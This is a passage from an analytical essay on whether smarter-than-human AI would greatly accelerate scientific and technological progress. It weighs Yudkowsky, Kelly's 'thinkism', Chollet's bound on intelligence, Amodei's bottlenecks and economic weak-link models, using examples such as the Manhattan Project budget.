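Anthropologists who study cultural evolution have a rival explanation. Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their technology mainly to cumulative culture, in which each generation copies what the previous one knew and adds a little, so no individual has to invent a kayak from nothing. His evidence includes groups that lost techniques. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the most knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated people in north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer made kayaks or bows. About forty years later, they learned again from Inuit newcomers.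 Tasmanians stopped making bone tools some time after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Henrich argues that their population was too small to maintain difficult skills, but other researchers dispute this and suggest that the Tasmanians may have needed the tools less.

The Greenland case is harder to explain away, because kayaks and bows were useful enough for people to readopt them promptly. Their brains had not changed in the meantime. Europe since the Middle Ages is a larger example of technology changing while brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky himself says the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because discoveries have had time to build on one another.

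He replies that culture itself depended on a cognitive change. If chimpanzees could transfer everything they knew directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Most people who study human origins would accept some version of this, but it leaves open another objection, which Yudkowsky sets out at length. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge. If most of the benefit came from crossing it, a mind smarter than ours cannot gain that benefit again.

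Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. People still cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, as AI systems could. He also asks why the printing press brought much larger gains than speech and writing if the decisive step had already been taken. He concedes that it is hard to tell from growth records whether a past gain was the last of its kind.

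The comparison with apes therefore gives no usable estimate of how much a further increase in intelligence would help. It is also odd evidence that better minds would need fewer experiments, because humans run vastly more experiments than other apes do. Yudkowsky explains the growth of brains by the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. Similarly, a mind that learned more from each experiment might need fewer of them for any one invention and still want more laboratories overall.

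### When several theories fit the same data

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist replied in detail to the claim about the falling apple. A video of an apple shows that things accelerate downwards, but not that masses attract each other. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. If anything, two apples falling side by side are evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, since they don't visibly move towards each other.

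Apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The essay's figure is about a tenth of that, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on the apples billions of times as hard. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with 160-kilogram balls and shield it from the air. The essay ends by revealing that its photographs of an apple and a field of grass come from computer animations whose code contains no general relativity, so no mind could have found the theory there.

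Commenters replied that Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity. It might even find general relativity a more natural hypothesis than Newton's theory, since the two predict nearly the same fall and general relativity's central equation is short. The spaceship also supports the commenters' argument, because Einstein began from the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same.

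Both sides can be right, because thinking of a theory is different from knowing that it is true. Even in *That Alien Message*, two incompatible theories of the first picture remain after years of study, and the brightest people on Earth cannot tell which is right until they see the first 128 digits of the second picture.

When several theories fit every observation made so far, reasoning alone can't establish which is right. We can prefer the simplest, but it may be wrong. A better mind could list the surviving theories sooner and work out which observation would decide between them, which might replace a decade of loosely planned experiments with one good one. Someone would still have to build any equipment that experiment needed, such as a balance like Cavendish's.

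### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Every measurement has some error, and quantum mechanics guarantees a little uncertainty even at the scale of atoms. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this limits what any intelligence can predict about such systems. For example, after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from local climate records.

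Better instruments extend the forecast only slightly. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round bumpers. An error the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, someone who knows the position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, and measuring it ten million times more precisely adds only ten more.

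But controlling a system doesn't always require predicting it in detail. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, commenters objected that expert players hardly need to predict the bounces because they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps where its path is regular. Some can reportedly play for days. Engineers likewise use fast, fairly simple corrections to confine the turbulent plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* added that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

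A short reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, adds that the argument would also rule out human planning, since people live among the same chaotic systems. The important question is how much regularity people have so far failed to find, and chaos theory provides no estimate of that.

Inventors can often work around chaos because they decide what to build. A wing designer, for example, needs to know the average lift but can ignore the path of each eddy. But people who study an ecosystem or a human body have to take the system as it is. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably, so a better mind would still have to keep measuring them.

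### Problems that are hard to compute

Some problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that extra computing power barely helps. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from, and each additional city multiplies that number. The technology writer Ramez Naam cites such problems, and the difficulty of simulating chemistry, to argue that greater intelligence would bring steeply diminishing returns.

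Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that these results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Programmers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1.9 million cities, they have found a route at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. People can also sometimes change the problem to make it easier, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

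Gwern also argues that a small advantage in solving problems can have large effects. By the chess rating formula, the best program of 2016 would have scored about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which gives it a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. The example applies less well to invention than to a contest where a slight edge takes the whole prize, since a slightly better battery design usually produces only a slightly better battery.

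In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern concludes that complexity theory proves at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent, and that finding a tighter limit requires analysing particular tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought this too dismissive, arguing that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for typical cases and approximate answers, and that simulating quantum mechanics is hard.

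That exception matters for technology because the behaviour of drugs and battery materials depends on quantum mechanics. If each extra electron doubles the work of an exact simulation, a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only ten more electrons. Gwern suggests that quantum computers could get around this, though somebody would have to build large enough ones. Meanwhile, chemists use approximations and find out where these fail by comparing them with experiments. A better mind might devise approximations that need less checking. Where it could not, experiments would still be the quickest way to learn how two chemicals interact.

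## The view that thinking is not what progress lacks

MacAskill and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the quantity or the quality of thinking matters more, but both expect more thinking to bring a great deal of new technology. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, calls this expectation "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He suspects it appeals mostly to people who like to think.

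### Kelly's argument

Kelly introduced the word "thinkism" in late 2008, in a post of that name on his blog, The Technium. He was answering a scenario like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI orders proteins by email. Within days of the AI becoming smarter than people, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Kelly supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who hoped to live to see it. Kelly says "not much" would happen the next day.

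Kelly's main examples are ageing and cancer. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every scientific paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Biologists have to get the rest from living things, and results take days, months or years because they depend on the speed of metabolism. He says an AI also couldn't produce a working fusion reactor in a day by studying the records of past experiments. (Kelly writes of fission experiments, in 2008 and again in 2017, but presumably means fusion.) He also argues that physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

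The collider example is a little exaggerated, since physicists can find new ideas in old data. Still, theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and nobody knew it existed until experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found it in 2012.

Kelly's main new argument in an April 2017 essay for the technology magazine Backchannel was about simulation. He argued that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so a model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He is probably right about that, but few engineers need such a model. An astronomer can calculate a century of a planet's orbit in a moment from little more than masses, positions and speeds. But nobody yet knows what a model of the body can safely leave out. Biologists mostly learn this by comparing their models with real cells, and they have to wait for the cells'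 processes to run at their natural speed.

In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter post on the same blog, Kelly adds persistence, imagination and intuition to his list of what intelligence needs. This weakens his argument. An AI system can repeat a tedious search without tiring. Imagination and intuition are part of cognitive labour, so an AI that did a skilled researcher's intellectual work would have to supply them too. Data, equipment and time are harder for an AI to supply, but Kelly had already listed them in the 2008 version.

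### How much Kelly concedes

Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery. In 2008 he wrote that the rate would "hopefully be significantly accelerated", and by 2017 he had replaced "hopefully" with "certainly". He denies only that great discoveries will follow within a day or a year of the AI's arrival.

So Kelly disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse less than the word "thinkism" suggests. They expect a century of progress in ten years, which is long enough for 120 consecutive month-long experiments. If engineers can make and test a new material in a month, 120 rounds may be plenty. Ageing research is much harder to fit into a decade, because laboratory mice live for two or three years. Ten years allows three to five successive studies of whether a treatment extends their lives, and no such study in people. Kelly's point about calendar time is therefore a serious objection to forecasts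 of a cure for ageing within a decade, but a weak one to forecasts about things that engineers can test quickly.

### The reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, treats the dispute as two questions: how much data a thinker needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster.

*Think Twice* lists inventions that came surprisingly late. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, and nobody made anything as complex for another 1,400 years. The microscope is a weaker example. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before they had microscopes, but a useful microscope needs better glass and finer grinding than a magnifying lens. Still, some inventions probably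 came centuries late because nobody had thought of them. Nobody knows how many such inventions are possible today, because they are hard to recognise until somebody makes them.

*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a 6-by-7-pixel picture, which takes only 168 bits to store. The example supports Kelly at least as well, since the participants needed so little new data because they had seen Napoleon's face before and supplied most of the information from memory.

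*Think Twice* suggests speeding up experiments by running many at once and making them smaller. One robotic system tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This raises throughput, but cells in the test still take as long to respond. Making an experiment smaller can shorten the wait for a result when something has to fall, but it doesn't make tissue age faster. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall from the top of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, whereas a grain of diamond dropped one millimetre in a vacuum takes about a seventieth of a second.

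A better argument in *Think Twice* is that biologists might be able to cure ageing without first understanding how cells age, which Kelly assumes they must do. It might be enough to repair the damage faster than it builds up, much as a mechanic can keep an old car running by replacing parts without knowing why each one wore out. This could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but researchers would still have to show that the repairs worked, and clinical trials take time.

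*Think Twice* accepts that researchers, human or artificial, will need physical experiments to check their models. Kelly is therefore right that new facts have to come from the world and that the speed of biological processes often limits how fast research can go. But he gives no evidence for his suggestion that thinking may be only a small part of science, and the inventions that came late are evidence against it.

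*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when it estimates that innovation ran three to four times as fast as before. That number is a guess, and two of the inventions it lists, radar and jet aircraft, already worked before the war began. Governments multiplied funding and factories as well as scientists, so the war doesn't show what the extra scientists achieved by themselves. People who disagree with *Think Twice* have since cited one wartime programme it mentions, the Manhattan Project, in support of their own view.

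### What the Manhattan Project's budget shows

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, made this argument in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, an October 2026 column in The Korea Times. He writes that the United States has already tried gathering a group of geniuses in one place, at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb. Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

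Mukunda credits the calculation to Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons. The figures appear in Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), although he took the table from another source. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same dollar amounts for the main sites.

| Item | Cost to the end of 1945 (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
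| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together come to 84 percent, or 82 percent without a research laboratory at Oak Ridge, so Mukunda's 80 percent is fair. His 4 percent for Los Alamos is also correct, but research comes to 9 percent in total when the separate research line and the Oak Ridge laboratory are included.

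Neither number measures thinking. About half of the Los Alamos money probably went on construction and other one-off costs. Engineers and chemists had to design the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the 84 percent presumably includes at least some of their pay. Wellerstein writes that the really hard parts were the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering, which official accounts left out because they were secret.

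Wellerstein concludes that the atomic bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. He adds that German scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to an industrial programme. This is good evidence for Kelly's claim that ideas alone do not make a technology, but much weaker evidence that more or better thinking would have made little difference.

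Suppose a baker pays $4 for a recipe and $96 for ingredients. The recipe is 4 percent of the cost, but the baker can't make the cake without it. A second copy would add nothing, while a better recipe that makes two cakes from the same ingredients would save $96 for a baker who wants two. The recipe's share of the cost therefore measures neither what the baker would lose without a recipe nor what a better one would add. Economists call the gain from a little more of an input its marginal contribution.

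Economists sometimes infer marginal contributions from cost shares. If doubling every input doubles output, and managers spend each dollar where it adds most, an input's cost share equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this kind of inference from labour's 70 percent share of research spending. If the inference held for the Manhattan Project, 10 percent more research would have produced about 0.9 percent more bombs. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a bomb as soon as possible, not the most bombs per dollar.

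Two details from Wellerstein suggest that better knowledge could have been worth far more than its share of the budget. The heavy water plants, which cost about a third as much as Los Alamos, were a backup in case graphite did not work in the Hanford reactors. Graphite did work, so the project could have saved that money if physicists had been sure of this earlier. After the first bomb test, Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium from the Little Boy bomb to make several bombs of a more efficient design. Groves refused because it would take too long, but a better design could have multiplied the number of bombs that the plants' uranium could supply.

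On the other hand, thinking alone could not have enriched uranium. If the design was finished before enough material was ready, more physicists would not have produced the bomb any sooner. The budget gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether the physicists' work or the plants' output was holding up the project at any given time.

Mukunda's other historical example fits his argument less well. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights knew from bicycles that a rider can keep an unstable machine upright by constant correction, and they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda reasonably concludes that intelligence needs quick feedback. But the Wrights also had a better idea than Langley and a cheaper way to test it, so in their case thinking made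 up for a lack of money.

### Chollet's upper bound

In his 2017 essay, Kelly also asked why anyone should assume that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, though he admitted he might be wrong to doubt it. François Chollet has since argued that intelligence cannot go much beyond that level.

Chollet's argument depends on his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, rather than how skilled it becomes. If two people take up chess with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

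In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes in Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning an efficiency that has a maximum. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks smart people have not quite reached the bound. Machines will have faster processing and larger memories, but in his view people can get most of these benefits from tools.

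How much a better mind could improve on human learning depends on how close people already are to the limit. If an ideal learner needs 20 observations for some task and a person needs 25, no mind can do the task with less than four-fifths of the person's data. If the person needs 2,000, a better mind might need only a hundredth of the person's data. Yudkowsky also accepts that a limit exists, but thinks people are very far from it. The posts that Smith quotes contain no measurement that would settle how far people are from the limit.

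Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which he designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising, don't show how close people come to the most efficient possible solver either. A high human score shows only that people can solve them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

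Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replies that people may be near the bound only on the kinds of problem that evolution prepared them for. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, so someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook may still be unable to see a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem people had failed to solve for decades, even with supercomputers. The example also supports Kelly's view, because AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

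Even if Chollet is right about the bound, it limits only how much a mind can learn from given data, not how much data it can collect or how many copies of it can work at once. Smith, writing in Noahpinion, takes the bound seriously but still thinks AI could bring large productivity gains, partly by capturing skills that nobody can write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss can fully explain how it makes them, because many employees each know different small tricks. He suggests that manufacturers could record their workers with cameras and sensors and have AI propose improvements to try. If that worked, the gains would come from more observations and more trials, as Kelly would expect.

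### Does the environment hold minds back?

Chollet made the broader claim in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that the present bottleneck is "our environment, not our brain". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges, and so would have achieved little with that gift. Even today, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve proportionately more.

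Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He points out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, or 10,000 times as fast. Comparing people therefore reveals little about a mind that much larger or faster than ours. He also argues that a mind may need some experience, but not so much that getting it slows progress. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play the board game Go far better than any person, in three days and without studying human games.

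AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without the culture that people depend on. But the rules of Go are simple and completely known, so the program could play millions of perfectly realistic games inside a computer. Nobody has such rules for a human cell, so the example does not refute Chollet's claim in fields where learning requires laboratory experiments.

Much of an AI researcher's environment is a computer, and Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold speedup would require thinking to take up 98 percent of research time, unless the researchers reorganised their work, as Yudkowsky expects them to. Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which implies that faster thinking would hardly speed up AI research.

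### What the view predicts

Kelly and Chollet don't say how much acceleration would prove them wrong. Mukunda comes closer to a prediction. He expects AI to help most where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, and much less with problems such as cancer. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some fields to advance much faster than others, so uneven progress would not show which view is right.

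Smith observes that in 2026 an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while daily life stayed much the same and productivity growth was decent but nothing special. This fits Kelly's view, but people who expect rapid progress could also have predicted it, since companies have had little time to use what AI can do.

A clearer test would be to increase intelligence while holding everything else fixed. Suppose two cancer laboratories have the same equipment and experiment budget, and one gets an AI far more capable than any researcher. Yudkowsky would expect that laboratory to need far fewer experiments for each discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect its lead to keep growing as it added more AI effort, while Amodei would expect a large gain that eventually levelled off. Kelly and Chollet should expect only a modest gain, and almost no further gain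 from replacing the AI with an even more capable one. They should also expect both laboratories to make less progress than a third with ordinary researchers and ten times as much experimental data.

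## The view that the gain is large but capped by the slowest inputs

Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before co-founding Anthropic, expects far more from AI than Kelly does, but still thinks the physical world will limit how fast it can produce results. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about the five to ten years after somebody builds an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The AI's owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the copies could order materials and direct experiments through a computer. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

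Amodei rejects two forecasts of what such a country would achieve. The first is that it would transform the world within days, which he thinks ignores the time needed to build hardware and run biological experiments. The second is that extra intelligence would add very little, because social obstacles and a lack of data already limit progress. He disagrees, saying he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner.

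### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei borrows the economists' idea of a marginal return, the gain from a little more of one input. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots hardly helps once every plane has one. He proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task and over what period. The answer depends on what else the task requires, and he lists five things that could run short.

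| Limit | Amodei's example | How intelligence might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little |
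| Human constraints | The law requires clinical trials | Improve the trials, or make some of them unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to slow the AI a lot at first and less as it finds ways around them. The cap on progress therefore rises over time, though he thinks it never disappears. In a footnote, he applies the same reasoning to an intelligence explosion. He thinks AI will probably help build smarter AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because the other limits will increasingly determine how fast science moves.

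Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay thought he had too quickly discounted what greater intelligence could do. One saw no argument that AI would stay only slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. Another asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no way round it, when AI would put more thought into it than our civilisation has put into any topic. Amodei's list doesn't answer this, since most of its entries describe what slows research today, and only the physical laws are certain to remain.

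### From one major discovery a year to ten

Amodei's best-known forecast is that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years' worth of major biological discoveries in five to ten years. He estimates that biologists now make about one such discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He bases the forecast on a guess that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

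He gives reasons for thinking that these discoveries depend on talent. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody thought promising. Others could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

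The CRISPR example is weaker than it sounds. In the 1980s, biologists noticed a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They had no good evidence that it belonged to an immune system until 2005, when they could compare it with databases of virus genes, and an experiment confirmed this in 2007. Gene editing followed in 2012. Biologists therefore spent much of those 25 years collecting data, and the period when only the idea was missing was closer to five years. Repeated success by the same scientist is also ambiguous evidence, because a scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets a better laboratory.

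The forecast also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much as the major discoveries do. Amodei says that almost everything else follows from those discoveries. If they account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, then a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery makes biology as a whole 5.5 times as fast. Five to ten years would then produce roughly 27 to 55 years of progress.

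Amodei doubts that AI could go much faster than this in a short time. A century of biology in one year would require animal experiments and new instruments to work on the first attempt. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because most major discoveries don't depend on one another and many teams could pursue them at once. His firmest limit is therefore on how quickly each discovery can be made, and he sets no firm limit on how many can be made at once.

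He thinks clinical trials would leave room for this. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If each new drug took about a year, a decade would allow several attempts. He concedes that if AI doubled the human lifespan within the decade, nobody could confirm it by then.

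Amodei's later essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI but puts more emphasis on how soon it could improve itself. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes his estimate that AI may be only one to two years from building its own successor without help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. The two essays are compatible, since an AI that improves itself quickly would still have to wait for cells to grow.

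### A formula with a ceiling

Economists can write the planes and pilots as a formula. A constant-elasticity production function combines several inputs and uses a single number, ρ (rho), to describe how easily one can replace another. Let C be cognitive labour and E everything else that research needs, such as experiments and equipment. If the two have equal weight, the amount of research is

Y = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

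When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and an extra hour of thinking can always replace a fixed amount of equipment. As ρ falls, replacement gets harder. At 0, more thinking always helps, but each doubling of it raises the result by the same percentage. Below 0, research needs some of both inputs, and the scarcer one has more influence on the result. If ρ is extremely negative, only the scarcer input counts, as with left and right shoes. The elasticity of substitution equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so it is below one whenever ρ is negative.

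A negative ρ puts a ceiling on what thinking can achieve by itself:

1. Set C and E to 1 today, so that Y is also 1.
2. Keep E at 1 and let C grow without limit.
3. Because ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks towards zero. For example, if ρ is −1, then C^ρ is 1 ÷ C.
4. Only the second term remains, so Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is the same as 2^(−1/ρ).

With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. The next table also shows how quickly research approaches the ceiling and how much progress a decade would bring if research jumped to the ceiling on the first day and stayed there. The last column uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea production function, with Y as the research effort.

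| ρ | Research with 100 times the thinking | Research with a million times the thinking | Ceiling | Years of normal progress in a decade at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6 | 24 | 32 | 54 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 3.99 | 4 | 20 |
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Even a 32-fold increase in research falls well short of a century of progress in a decade, because discoveries keep getting harder while research stays at the ceiling. But this result depends heavily on weighting the inputs equally. Economists often set an input's weight by its share of spending. If thinking's share is s, the ceiling becomes (1 − s)^(1/ρ). MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking 70 percent, which raises the three ceilings to about 410, 11 and 3.3. By the same calculation as before, a decade at those ceilings would produce about 110, 35 or 18 years of progress.

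So someone can accept a ceiling on how much thinking can speed up progress and still expect a century of progress in a decade, if ρ is only slightly negative and thinking's share, s, is large. When ρ is −1, the ceiling is 1 ÷ (1 − s), the same limit Amdahl's law set for the shopper's trip. Economists have tried to estimate ρ for AI research, but most models of technology as a whole take their value of ρ from elsewhere.

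### Weak links in the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, work consists of many necessary tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If some tasks are hard to automate, they can hold down growth however cheap the others become. Growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

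Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, add numbers to this model. They call the essential tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 (a ρ of about −2.3). They first calculate how much GDP would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same. For software, which accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, the gain would be less than 2 percent. If AI made all cognitive work infinitely productive, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain would be about 18 percent.

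These figures describe a single jump in output, so they leave out any inventions that the extra thinking would produce. They also depend strongly on the elasticity. For the same third of GDP, Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by 50 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and more than triple if it is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti choose the elasticity mainly from studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour. One literature survey finds an average of 0.3, while some recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. They also cite the fact that a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of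 it as it got cheaper that its share would have grown.

Their second model includes research. AI helps to produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In one version, machines throughout the economy continue to improve at their historical rate. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In another version, every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and if AI eventually takes over every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. (No real economy could do that, but the result means that nothing in the model stops the acceleration.)

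The long-run gain depends heavily on whether a few tasks remain that only people can do. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at 95 percent of equally important tasks but can never do the other 5 percent. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises less than fourfold, then grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks. In the slower version of the model, though, it would take about 75 years to tell from growth figures whether such tasks exist.

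Jones and Tonetti find evidence in American history that these last tasks matter. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they used, later growth in total factor productivity would have been at least 87 percent lower. They asked ChatGPT to estimate when firms automated each task, a step they call heroic. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did, but that minimum falls to 0.1 when they halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT gave.

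Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes how much weak links will constrain growth. It puts growth in Charles Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, on the view that AI will automate tasks sooner than Jones assumes. Jones expects the large gains to come late, and says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

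### Weak links in the laboratory

Benjamin Jones's own model, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), is closer to the present question because it concerns research and not the whole economy. It describes a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among many tasks, some done by people and the others by machines. Wages account for about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines, materials and buildings. In his main examples, he sets ρ at −1.

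| What becomes infinitely productive | Most that research can speed up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything that machines and materials do now | 2.25 times |
| All of that, plus a quarter of the tasks people do | 4 times |
| All of that, plus nine-tenths of the tasks people do | 225 times |

These limits are higher than the formula for fixed inputs gives. If a third of the inputs became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, research would speed up 1.5 times. But the laboratory could also move the money it spent on that third to the remaining tasks and do 1.5 times as much of them, which would bring the total speedup to 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5).

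The last row overstates the gain from an intelligence explosion, because it assumes that telescopes, chemicals and buildings also become infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones warns about this but doesn't give a figure. If AI can replace only half of what machines and materials do, his formula gives a limit of about 18 for the last row. Even if AI also did everything that people do, the limit would be 36.

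In this model, research can become ten times as fast only if AI takes over roughly half of the tasks that human researchers do. Benjamin Jones argues that if more than half of those tasks need a physical presence, Amodei's "country of geniuses" can't produce a tenfold acceleration, however clever its members are. Amodei says that AI would do nearly everything biologists do, by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to run. The robots would count as automation, but a technician who follows an AI's instructions still takes as long to prepare samples. The disagreement is therefore partly about how soon robots will be good enough to do the physical work.

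Benjamin Jones bases his choice of −1 on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated the number for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that it was negative in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. However, the study compared teams with different members, so it measures how far one researcher can make up for another. The same number may not apply to thinking and experiments.

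His other evidence is that enormous gains at single tasks have had modest effects before. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up one task achieves little, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over many tasks at once. Benjamin Jones agrees that such AI could be very different.

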